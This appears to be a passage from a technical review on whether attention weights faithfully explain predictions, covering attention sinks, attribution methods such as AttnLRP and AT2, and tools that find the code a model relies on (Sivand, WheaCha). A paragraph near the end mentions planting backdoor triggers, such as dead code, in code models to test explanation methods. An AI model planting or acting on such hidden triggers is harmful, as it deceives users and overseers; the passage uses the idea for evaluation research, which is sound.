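Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". If a model predicts a negative rating, "good service" presumably counts against that prediction, yet a heat map shades both phrases in the same colour.

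Their faithfulness violation test checks for this error. It takes the token with the largest absolute explanation score and computes that token's leave-one-out score from the model's confidence in its original prediction. A positive explanation score implies that the token supported the prediction, so the leave-one-out score should be positive too. If the two scores have opposite signs, the explanation has failed for that input. Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine explanation methods, eight models and nine datasets, and averaged over three ways of removing a token.

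One method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, $\alpha_t \,\partial \hat{y} / \partial \alpha_t$. For a classifier with one attention step and a linear output layer, the gradient of the label's score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $\theta \cdot h_t$, so the product is exactly what position $t$ adds to the score. In the example with the values 0.1, 2 and −1, and $\theta = 1$, the products are 0.067, 0.490 and −0.090. The product accounts for the size and sign of each value, but it still measures the contribution of a position, so it doesn't correct for contextual mixing in the encoder.

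In the table, "simpler models" are classifiers and question-answering models with recurrent or convolutional encoders or with image features. The transformers are two models that answer questions about images. The last column gives the average fall in the transformers' confidence when Liu and colleagues removed the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so higher is better.

| Explanation method | Wrong sign, simpler models | Wrong sign, transformers | Fall in confidence, transformers |
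|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Weight × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Rollout | – | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Weight × gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 28.7% | 0.127 |
| Weight × gradient, all layers | – | 21.2% | 0.318 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% | 0.120 |

For the transformers, the most attended token was the wrong kind of evidence almost as often as a random one. But the last column shows that removing the tokens with the most attention lowered the models' confidence far more than removing random ones. The weights therefore contain information about which tokens matter as a group, even though the single highest weight is a poor guide. Using vector lengths improved the results only slightly. Rollout did worse than the plain weights on this measure and on the three others that Liu and colleagues took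 from earlier work, so the gains Abnar and Zuidema found in their verb model did not carry over.

Combining weights with gradients in every layer worked best but still got the sign wrong for about one input in five. Integrated Gradients did well on the simpler models but badly on the transformers.

Liu and colleagues emphasised that explanations need to distinguish positive from negative effects, but their ablation suggests that this is only part of why gradients help. On the Yelp review dataset, the share of violations fell from 31% with the plain weights to 2% with the full product. Keeping only the sign of the gradient gave 16%, and keeping only its absolute value, which cannot produce a negative score, gave 15%. The two other datasets they reported showed the same pattern. The size of the gradient probably helps to pick a token that matters at all. The test counts a violation even if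 removing the token raises the confidence by a negligible amount, so any method that often selects irrelevant tokens will fail it nearly half the time.

### Why models attend to tokens they hardly use

Large language models put much of their attention on the first token of their input, even when that token means nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds this pattern, called an attention sink, in language models of all sizes and for many kinds of input. Sinks emerge during training, once the model has learned effectively from enough data. The paper describes the sink as a place to store surplus attention, which may contribute nothing to the attention head's sum of values.

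The surplus attention arises because a head's softmax weights must sum to 1. Suppose a head is useful only when the text contains a person's name, and this text has none. The head cannot set all its weights to zero, but it can put 0.96 on a first token whose value vector has a length of 0.01. If the other value vectors have a length of 1, the head adds a vector no longer than about 0.05 to the model's state. Without this attention sink, the head would have to spread its full weight over the other irrelevant tokens and add a mixture of their value vectors.

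The same paper supports this account with an experiment that replaces softmax with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately and does not require the weights to sum to 1. Models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention develop no sinks. The paper concludes that softmax normalisation is at least partly responsible for sinks.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue from theory and experiments that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer mixes vectors from different positions, and after enough layers the vectors could become too alike to be useful. A head that attends mostly to the sink leaves the vectors nearly unchanged. They also found that sinks depend on the length of the context, the depth of the model and the way training packs texts together. The over-mixing account fits well with the softmax explanation,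 which accounts for where unused weight goes but not for why so many heads have it.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) removes sinks by changing the architecture. The model multiplies the attention output by gate values that it computes from the current position and that are often close to zero. Models with this gate showed no sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that ordinary softmax transformers need sinks for tasks that require responding to a trigger. The two papers' claims are compatible because a gate gives the model another way to add nothing.

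The usual way to deal with sinks in a heat map is to hide them, as Sternfeld and colleagues did by zeroing the weights on the first two tokens. This can make the map more misleading. If the sink has a weight of 0.96, "Paris" 0.03 and "in" 0.01, removing the sink and rescaling gives "Paris" 0.75, although the head may have contributed almost nothing. Multiplying each weight by the length of its token's vector, without rescaling, avoids this error. In a gated model the weights may look sensible without these corrections, but any reading of them must include the gate, because a gate near zero cancels the head's output however its weights are distributed.

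### Attribution for current language models

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) follows all the routes through a network instead of attention alone. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes, LRP starts with the score of the output to be explained and works backwards, dividing the score among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. For example, the score of 0.467 from the sum in the first example could divide into 0.067, 0.490 and −0.090. Each kind of layer needs its own rule for dividing the score, and early versions for transformers applied these rules only inside the attention blocks, leaving out the feed-forward networks.

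AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts the rules to transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses a close variant, writes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient:

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

Here $z$ is the output to be explained and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The modification is a set of special backward rules at the non-linear, attention and normalisation layers. The calculation takes a single backward pass, so it needs about as much compute as an ordinary gradient. The scores can be positive or negative.

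Researchers still disagree about whether these methods are faithful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP scores don't match the effect of removing tokens, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the existing versions for transformers don't account for positional information. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests AttnLRP on a different problem, identifying the attention heads and feed-forward networks that matter for a task. AttnLRP scored slightly below Integrated Gradients in all ten comparisons, but this is weak evidence of how well it ranks input tokens.

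Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used experiments to learn how to combine attention weights. Their example is a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. The model, Phi-3.5-mini, answers correctly and adds that the kicker's three goals were from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to exactly these numbers in the source text. Two other heads they show attend to seemingly unrelated words, and averaging over all heads gives the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

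Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a piece of the input $s$ as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on $s$, averaged over the words of the output sentence. Suppose there are two heads, with coefficients 0.2 and 3. One token gets weights of 0.7 and 0.1 from them, and another gets 0.1 and 0.6. The plain averages are 0.40 and 0.35, but the AT2 scores are 0.44 and 1.82, so the second token ranks well ahead.

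To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 versions of each of 2,000 examples, deleting each token with a 50% chance. For each version, they recorded the probability that the model still assigned to its original sentence. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these probabilities (on a logit scale) from the total score of the remaining tokens. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. The method should also handle redundant evidence better than leave-one-out, because some versions are missing both "awful" and "terrible".

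Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models of moderate size. Two answered questions and summarised news from a given text. The third, a reasoning model, wrote out intermediate thoughts before its answer, and the task was to find the thoughts that the answer depended on. The researchers measured how much the probability of the output fell when they deleted the five highest-scoring pieces, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It performed about as well as fitting a separate model to many deletions for every example, which requires at least 32 extra runs per example, whereas AT2 takes less than half the time of one run.

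The coefficients also worked on tasks other than those used to fit them, so they seem to capture something stable about the heads. The most useful heads were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout the other two models, so a rule such as "use the last layer" would not safely replace fitting.

This is the best evidence that attention weights in large language models contain faithful information about influence. However, it is impossible to tell from the weights alone which heads to trust, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to delete tokens to find out. They also evaluated AT2 with the same kind of deletions they used to fit it, and they claim it is faithful only in the sense that it predicts the effects of such deletions. AT2 is worth using when there are thousands of outputs to trace, but a developer investigating a single prompt might as well delete parts of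 it directly.

### Why a head attends and what it copies

A correct list of influential tokens can still leave out most of the explanation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic give an example in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier method could show that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". They called this "not a useful explanation" because it didn't show why the model attended to that token rather than another.

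Their new method describes the vector at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that a separately trained network has extracted from the model and that researchers label by the texts in which they are active. The score before the softmax is a product of the query position's vector and the key position's vector, so it can be expanded into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

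$$\text{score} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} q_a\, k_b\, \left(u_a^\top W_{QK}\, u_b\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $q_a$ and $k_b$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, $u_a$ and $u_b$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show what made the head attend. At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only in the attention score calculations of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

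They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later head compensates. If so, deleting a single head's attention can make it look unimportant even though the model normally relies on it, just as leave-one-out can make redundant words look unimportant.

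What a head copies needs a separate calculation. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, Kamath and colleagues computed each head's contribution as

$$a_s a_t\left(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\right)\cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The last factor is the attention weight between the two positions. The other factors are the strengths of the features and how strongly the head's value and output matrices turn one feature into the other. The weight measures how much the head takes from a position, and the term in brackets determines how that affects the target.

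In their most instructive example, the model answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". A different set of heads at the colour word attends to "banana" in each case. Some attend when the colour fits the fruit and signal that the statement is plausible, while others attend when it does not fit and signal that something is wrong. A heat map averaged over heads could therefore highlight "banana" both times, and "banana" would be influential both times, but neither fact would explain why the answers differ. By replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the calculation of these heads' attention, Kamath and colleagues shifted the attention from one group to the other and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

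The interventions make these case studies more convincing than plausible labels alone would, but the studies cover a handful of short prompts and one company's model. The method also explains the score of one position at a time, while the weight depends on how that score compares with all the others. Finding out what kept a head from attending elsewhere still takes manual inspection. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attended to the option "1945" because it carried a feature for correct answers. They could not fully trace how the model identified it as correct, because the relevant inputs lay in the part of the vectors that their features did not capture.

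## How can one establish which parts of a program a code model uses?

To test whether attention weights show which parts of an input a model depends on, a researcher must identify those parts without using the weights. One way is to remove parts of the input and run the model again. This method works better for programs than for ordinary text.

A parser divides a program into statements and expressions by fixed rules, so a tool can remove any of these parts automatically. It can also replace an identifier (the name a programmer gave to a variable or function) with one that does not appear in the model's training data. This removes the name's meaning without changing the program's structure. Most code models accept programs that would not compile, so researchers can query them with fragments. For a task such as naming a method, a change in the prediction is also easy to detect.

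### Shrinking a program while the prediction holds

*Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) introduces Sivand, a tool that keeps removing parts of a program as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Sivand uses delta debugging, a software-testing algorithm that shrinks an input that makes a program fail.

Sivand first splits the program into two parts. If the model makes its original prediction from one part alone, Sivand keeps that part and starts again. Otherwise it tries leaving out one part at a time, and keeps the shorter program if the prediction stays the same. When neither works, it splits the program into smaller parts. It stops when the program is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining token would change the prediction. A shorter program might still give the same prediction, because removing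 two tokens together could preserve it even if removing either one alone would not.

In one example, code2vec correctly predicts the name of an Android method, `onCreate`, from its body. The body calls the parent class's method of the same name and then sets up a screen layout, and a programmer could guess the name from either. Sivand, cutting character by character, reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, where the first `onCreate` is the name to predict. Code2vec still predicted it with a score of 0.79, so it needed neither the layout call nor the reference to the parent class. The score had fallen to 0.46 at an earlier step and then risen to 0.86 after further cuts, so it does not decline steadily as information is removed.

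Rabin and colleagues tested two models that name Java methods and two, a transformer and a recurrent network, that find misused variables in Python functions. On average, Sivand removed 61% to 62% of the tokens it was allowed to remove for the naming models, 89% for the transformer and 94% for the recurrent network. It could shorten programs about as much when the model's prediction was wrong as when it was right.

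Sivand can also keep different parts of the same program for different models. One Python function passes the variable `mtime` to a call that should receive `name`. Sivand mainly kept the faulty call for the recurrent network, while for the transformer it kept a later line that assigns a value to `mtime`. Both are reasonable clues to the bug, the second because the function has already used `mtime` by that point.

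Rabin and colleagues acknowledged that their approach suits models that rely on a few separate features. If a model based its prediction on the number of lines in a program, for example, a shortened program would not show this. A more serious problem is that a fragment that produces the prediction by itself may have played no part in the prediction for the full program.

### The definition of wheat

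Wang and colleagues first posted WheaCha in February 2021, a few months before Sivand appeared, and criticised Sivand on this point in the July 2022 version. Their example is a Java method that inserts an item into a list. It gets the list `mItems` from a call to `retQueue()` and returns early if the requested position is too large. Otherwise it calls `mItems.add(position, genItem())`, sends a notification and logs the text "Add item;". The model seq-GNN, which represents programs as graphs, predicts the name `addItem` for this method with probability 0.743. Its second choice is `retQueue`, at 0.101.

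Seq-GNN still predicts `addItem` when given only the statement `log("Add item;");`. But when Wang and colleagues removed that statement from the full method, the probabilities of the top five names barely changed. The call `mItems.add();` is also enough by itself to produce `addItem`, and removing it from the full method changes the prediction to `retQueue`. The log statement is still present but no longer produces `addItem`, presumably because the rest of the method now makes another name more likely. Testing a fragment alone can therefore exaggerate its importance in the full program, because the test leaves out code that supports other names.

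For this reason, Wang and colleagues required wheat to pass both tests. Let $M(P)$ be the prediction of model $M$ for program $P$. The wheat $W$ is a set of statements that meets four requirements:

- **Constituent:** the tokens of $W$ occur in $P$ in the same order, possibly with gaps between them.
- **Sufficient:** the model makes the same prediction from $W$ alone, so $M(W) = M(P)$.
- **Necessary:** the prediction changes without $W$, so $M(P \setminus W) \neq M(P)$.
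- **Minimum:** no shorter set of statements meets the other three requirements.

Without the last requirement, the whole method body would qualify. Wang and colleagues used this to prove that wheat always exists. The body meets the first three requirements and there are only finitely many shorter candidates, so one qualifying candidate must be the shortest. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes when the body is removed. A bug detector that outputs "no bug" for an empty function would break this assumption. The definition also allows several sets to tie for the shortest.

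The tool subtracts $W$ from $P$ by removing the corresponding branches of the syntax tree, rather than simply deleting text, and attaching any disconnected parts to the branch above. For example, after it subtracts `mItems.add();`, the two arguments `position` and `genItem()` remain in the method as separate statements.

### Reduce and Mutate

A program of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible subsets. Wang and colleagues count nineteen tokens in the example, which gives more than half a million subsets. Delta debugging avoids testing them all, but it works well only if adding code to a fragment that passes the tests never makes it fail. Neural networks don't behave this way. When Wang and colleagues applied delta debugging with both tests to the example, it got stuck at `size(); return; mItems.add(position);`. Removing any one of `size`, `return` or `position` changed the prediction, even though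 the remaining code still contained the wheat.

Their own tool, HuoYan, searches in two steps. The first, Reduce, breaks the method into statements and tests each one for sufficiency and necessity. If no statement passes both tests, it tries every pair, then every group of three, and so on. In the example, `mItems.add(position, genItem());` is the only statement that passes both tests on its own.

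The second step, Mutate, goes through the syntax tree of that statement from the bottom up and tries to delete each element. If a deletion fails, it tries replacing the element with an unknown name. This covers expressions such as `foo.bar`, where the prediction may depend on `foo` having a field but not on the field's name being `bar`. Mutate repeats the procedure until nothing else changes. In the example, the prediction depends on both `mItems` and `add`, and either deleting or renaming `mItems` changes it. The two arguments can be deleted, which leaves `mItems.add();` as the wheat.

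The search could take exponential time in the worst case, but in over a million programs Reduce never needed more than three statements. HuoYan took between 8 and 20 seconds per program on average, depending on the model and dataset.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to four models: code2vec and seq-GNN, which name Java methods; GGNN, a graph network that detects misused variables in C#; and CodeBERT, which they used to write descriptions of Java code. The wheat was short, averaging 5.7 to 9.9 tokens, whereas delta debugging left 10.0 to 17.1. They report that wheat never exceeds 15 tokens, but their statistics for a later check include some with 16 or 17.

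The wheat is also simple. Wang and colleagues called wheat lexical if each of its statements is a single identifier. For one sorting method, the wheat is just the variable name `swapped`. Lexical wheat made up 49% of cases for CodeBERT, 53% for GGNN, 50% to 59% for code2vec and 64% to 78% for seq-GNN. Almost all the rest was syntactic, meaning that at least one statement contained an expression. For a method called `nextInt`, the wheat is a return statement containing `parseInt(nextToken())`. Seq-GNN and GGNN also receive information about how values pass through a program, but their wheat included this information in fewer than 3% of cases.

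### Predictions for unnatural fragments

Wang and colleagues treated wheat as the ground truth when they evaluated attention and attribution methods. That choice is open to doubt, partly because a fragment such as `mItems.add();` looks unlike the complete methods in the training data, so the model's response to it may be accidental.

To address this, they added fragments to the training data and retrained the models. They ran Reduce on the training programs, produced further fragments by randomly deleting or altering expressions, and gave each fragment the label of the program it came from. They recruited 458 students and 84 professional developers to judge whether the labels fitted. They kept a label only if two people accepted it, and gave rejected fragments a new label that did not occur in the original data. For one dataset of Java methods, this added 336,938 fragments to 665,115 training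 programs.

After retraining, 92.5% to 97.3% of test programs kept exactly the same wheat, and at most 3.9% had entirely different wheat. Sivand's results were much less stable, with only 38% to 46% of its fragments unchanged. Some of that instability is expected, because Sivand returns the first 1-minimal program it reaches and there may be many.

This is considerable evidence that wheat is not an artefact of strange inputs, but the experiment is less independent than it looks. Retraining taught the models to predict `addItem` from fragments of methods with that name, provided that people found the label sensible, so it is not surprising that such fragments remained sufficient. As Wang and colleagues describe them, the programs added for retraining also resemble the small fragments in the sufficiency test rather than the damaged programs in the necessity test, which are closer to normal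 code, though not always very close.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) avoids unnatural fragments in another way. It hides a few tokens and uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, to propose replacements. If an edit changes the prediction, it serves as the explanation. The edited program stays close to the code the model was trained on, but the result depends on which replacements the language model proposes. The method also tests only whether changing some tokens alters the prediction, not whether those tokens alone would be enough to produce it.

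### Whether the search finds the shortest answer

HuoYan is not guaranteed to find the minimum that the definition requires, because Mutate stops when it can no longer remove any single element and could miss shorter wheat. To check for this, Wang and colleagues tried every shorter subsequence of tokens for 79,208 programs, which took almost three months, and never found shorter wheat.

That settles the matter for the programs they checked. But to make the calculation feasible, they had chosen methods that were short or for which HuoYan had found small wheat, which left out the cases where a search is most likely to fail. The breakdown of the 79,208 programs lists code2vec, seq-GNN and two other models, but not GGNN or CodeBERT. An exhaustive search can confirm only that wheat satisfies the definition, not that the definition identifies what the model used.

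### Redundant cues

Suppose a model predicts `addItem` if a method contains either the word `add` or the word `insert`, and a method contains both. Each word is sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary, because the model still predicts `addItem` when only one is removed. The wheat must then include both words, even though one would have been enough. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that removal tests in general have the same trouble with such cases as leave-one-out.

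The result can be stranger if one of the cues has two parts. Suppose the model predicts `addItem` if it finds either `add` or both `insert` and `item`, and otherwise predicts `other`. The method contains all three words and the irrelevant word `log`.

| Words kept | Prediction from these words | Prediction from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| add | addItem | addItem |
| insert, item | addItem | addItem |
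| insert | other | addItem |
| add, insert | addItem | other |
| add, item | addItem | other |

Only the last two sets pass both tests, and they are equally short, so the method yields two sets of wheat. Each contains `add` and half of the other cue. That half doesn't help make the set sufficient, since `insert` has no effect without `item`. It is included only because removing it disables the backup.

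An explanation that listed only `add` would not cover this wheat, although `add` is the only word that can produce the prediction by itself. Leave-one-out would score all four words zero. If absent words count as deleted, SHAP would give 2/3 to `add`, 1/6 each to `insert` and `item`, and 0 to `log`. These scores disagree even though we know the model's rule completely, because each measures a different kind of dependence. Wheat should therefore be treated as another kind of explanation, with unusually clear tests, rather than as a neutral record of what happened inside the model.

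How much this matters depends on how common redundancy is. If four statements could each produce the same prediction regardless of what else was present, the wheat would have to include all four. Reduce never needed more than three statements, so redundancy on that scale must be very rare. Redundancy between two cues could still be common.

### Training a model to use a known cue

Experimenters can also plant a cue in the training data, so that they know what the model must have used. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. Nothing else in a review predicted its label, so a model could beat chance on new reviews only by using the articles.

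A BiLSTM with one attention step classified over 97% of the test reviews correctly. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight. Over eleven training runs, their share averaged 10.3%, still close to the 7.9% that evenly spread attention would give them. In a second dataset, only the articles in the first half of each review indicated the label. One model put all its attention on these articles, but this did not hold when Zhou and colleagues repeated the training. The average share was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

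The recurrent encoder may have carried the information from the articles to other positions. But anyone reading the heat map would have missed the articles, even though the model undoubtedly used them here.

This argument depends on the labels being random. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier image dataset in which the background always matched the animal in the foreground, and found that a model trained on it could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone. A model therefore may not depend on a planted cue, even one that predicts the label perfectly.

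Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the real labels in ordinary text datasets and enlarged the datasets by 20% with altered examples. They inserted invented tokens into these examples to determine the label, which depended on a single token, a combination of two, or the order of two. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on altered test examples, so they had learned the planted rule. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same test, which is chance, so nothing else in the examples could have given the right answers.

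They tested attribution methods but not attention, and the results varied greatly with the model. For BERT, ranking tokens by the length of the gradient put the planted tokens at the top 87% to 100% of the time. On recurrent models, the same method found only about half of the planted tokens in most datasets. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline found almost every planted token in the recurrent models, but its precision on BERT was only 29% to 59%. This matters for code because Wang and colleagues used an all-zero baseline when they compared Integrated Gradients with wheat, so a poor match between the two could reflect a weakness of Integrated Gradients rather than a difference in what counts as an explanation.

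Planted cues can be redundant too. Bastings and colleagues chose the new labels at random, so in about half of the altered film reviews the original sentiment agreed with the planted token. Deleting the token from such a review may leave the prediction unchanged, in which case the token alone would not be wheat. They also tried examples in which the token always contradicted the original label, which removes this redundancy, and got very similar results.

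An explanation method should also not highlight the cue when the model does not use it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tests this on images that contain a planted signal, comparing explanations from a model that relies on the signal with explanations from a normal model. If the two look alike, highlighting the signal is a false alarm.

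The same kind of test is feasible for code. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) reviews attacks that plant triggers in code models, including dead code that has no effect on what a program does. A researcher could train a model to follow such a trigger, use the two checks to confirm that it does, and see whether HuoYan returns the trigger as wheat. In the 2022 version of WheaCha, Wang and colleagues relied on retraining and exhaustive search instead. Success with a planted trigger would show that the method can recover one strong, artificial cue. It would be weaker evidence about ordinary programs, where several natural cues may support the same prediction and nobody knows in advance which ones the model uses.

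## How often does attention cover the parts of a program that a code model uses?

To test attention as an explanation method, Wang and colleagues ranked the features of each program by attention weight, selected the top N%, and checked whether the selection contained all of the program's wheat. Full coverage is the share of programs that pass this check. They did the same with rankings from Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

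An attribution method ranks features but doesn't show where the important ones end. A cut-off could separate them from the rest if they always ranked first, but one of the paper's examples suggests that they don't. Code2seq, a relative of code2vec that writes a method's name piece by piece, correctly named a method `addItem`. None of the five tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest was in the wheat, the part of the program that the model used.

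The full experiment used only the 79,208 programs where an exhaustive search had found no shorter wheat than the tool's. On other programs, a method might have lost points for finding a better answer than the tool did.

### Attention beside Integrated Gradients and SHAP

In the July 2022 version of the paper, the most attended 10% of features contained all of the wheat in 52.5% of programs for code2vec, 42.0% for CodeBERT, 41.4% for seq-GNN and 38.2% for GGNN. Extending the selection to the top 90% raised these figures to 69.2%, 63.1%, 60.1% and 61.2%.

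A 2021 version has the same figures for code2vec and seq-GNN, but its other two models are code2seq and the extreme summarizer, a convolutional network with attention that also predicts method names. The table gives the percentage of programs with full coverage in that version.

| Model | Ranking by | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% | Top 70% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Attention | 52.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
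| | Integrated Gradients | 8.2 | 11.4 | 13.9 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| | SHAP | 4.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 55.2 |
| code2seq | Attention | 35.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 10.4 | 23.0 |
| | SHAP | 3.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 48.6 |
| seq-GNN | Attention | 41.4 | 45.8 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 60.1 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 1.7 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 17.9 | 25.5 |
| | SHAP | 6.1 | 9.3 | 12.0 | 38.2 | 100.0 |
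| Extreme summarizer | Attention | 35.7 | 40.5 | 44.7 | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 12.1 | 16.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| | SHAP | 10.4 | 24.8 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 73.8 |

Wang and colleagues had not expected attention to do best. For selections up to the top 70%, it leads on every model, usually by a wide margin. At 90%, SHAP overtakes it on two of these four models, and on three of the four in the 2022 version. SHAP's lead at 90% matters little, because a selection that leaves out so little of the program would hardly serve as an explanation.

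Supporters of attention as explanation can cite the first column. For code2vec, just the most attended tenth of the features contains all the wheat in more than half of the programs. With the attribution methods that critics recommend instead of attention, the top tenth contains all the wheat in at most 12% of programs.

The same numbers are also evidence against the view. For every model except code2vec, the most attended tenth of tokens leaves out some of the wheat in most programs. In the 2022 version, between 31% and 40% of programs have at least one wheat token in the least attended tenth, where someone reading a heat map would probably overlook it. Wang and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods is good at finding wheat.

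They also noticed that attention's coverage starts high and then grows slowly, and took this as a sign that attention helps a model learn the right features. But the slow growth also means that if the darkest tokens in a heat map leave out something the model uses, including the paler ones doesn't help much. For code2vec, the most attended tenth of the features fails to cover what the model uses in 47.5% of programs, and adding the next 80% of the features fixes only about a third of those failures. For the extreme summarizer, it fixes less than a quarter.

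### What a random selection would cover

The paper has no chance baseline, but a rough one is easy to work out. If a random selection contains a share $p$ of the tokens, and the wheat has $k$ tokens, the chance that all of them fall inside is about

$$P(\text{full coverage}) \approx p^k.$$

Among the verified code2vec programs, the median wheat has eight tokens. With $k = 8$, randomly selecting 90% of a program's tokens would cover the wheat in about 43% of programs. Coverage falls to 6% when 70% of the tokens are selected, 0.4% at 50% and practically zero at 10%. These estimates are slightly too high for short programs (the 43% would be 39% in a program of 40 tokens). But they also ignore variation in wheat length, which raises the average because short wheat is much easier to cover.

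By this measure, attention's result at the 10% mark is far above chance. Its failures at the 90% mark also look less serious, because a random ranking would put at least one token of an eight-token wheat in the bottom tenth in 57% of programs.

Integrated Gradients does worse than a random ranking at 90%, with coverage of 23% to 34% in the 2021 version and 23% to 30% in the 2022 version. Outperforming it is therefore only weak evidence in attention's favour.

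A second baseline needs no assumption about length. Wang and colleagues also reported the average share of the wheat's tokens inside each selection, whether or not the selection contained all of them. A random selection of 10% of the tokens contains 10% of the wheat on average, and likewise for other sizes. The next table shows their figures for the top 10% and, by subtraction, the share outside the top 90%. All values are percentages of the wheat's tokens.

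| Ranking and position | code2vec | code2seq | seq-GNN | Extreme summarizer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, top 10% | 70.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 10 |
| Attention, outside the top 90% | 15.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 | 26.5 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients, top 10% | 27.6 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 39.0 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients, outside the top 90% | 49.9 | 53.2 | 51.9 | 38.6 | 10 |
| SHAP, top 10% | 11.2 | 14.2 | 16.3 | 25.0 | 10 |
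| SHAP, outside the top 90% | 17.8 | 23.1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 10 |

The tenth of features with the most attention contains 50% to 70% of the wheat (the features the model uses), five to seven times as much as expected by chance. This is probably the strongest result in favor of attention in the experiment. But the tenth with the least attention also contains more wheat than expected by chance, up to nearly three times as much for code2seq. The middle 80% of features contain very little of the wheat, only 14% for code2vec.

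At the 90% mark, attention beats chance when one counts whole programs but falls short of it when one counts tokens, because a program with any wheat outside the top 90% tends to have much of it there. For code2vec, 30.8% of programs have some wheat outside the top 90%, and on average over all programs, 15.3% of the wheat lies there. If the 15.3% is an average of per-program shares, the affected programs are missing about half of their wheat on average. The same division gives between half and two thirds for the other three models.

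For Integrated Gradients, the bottom of the ranking contains far more of the wheat than the top does on three of the models. An uninformative method would spread the wheat evenly, so something more specific must have gone wrong. The published numbers fit two possible explanations. The ranking may have used signed scores, with the wheat tokens receiving large negative ones, or many wheat tokens may have had no score and ended up last by default.

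On code2vec, SHAP's top tenth also hardly beats chance, and its selections at every later mark contain less of the wheat than random selections would. For seq-GNN, full coverage jumps from 38% of programs at the 70% mark to all programs at 90%. No other ranking in the experiment comes near 100%, and the paper does not explain the jump.

These results don't prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are poor methods in general, since they may be measuring something other than wheat, as the worked examples with redundant cues suggest. But they were often no better than guessing here, so attention's advantage over them is weak evidence. A much stronger argument is that the most attended tenth contains most of the wheat, provided that the tenth really is a tenth of the tokens.

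### A tenth of what?

Full coverage of 52.5% is surprisingly high for a selection as small as the top tenth of a program's tokens. Eight tokens of wheat fit into the top tenth only if the program has at least 80 tokens. At least half of the verified code2vec programs have wheat of eight tokens or more, but the median program in that group has five statements, and the longest has twelve. Wang and colleagues counted nineteen tokens in their `addItem` example, so its top tenth has room for two at most.

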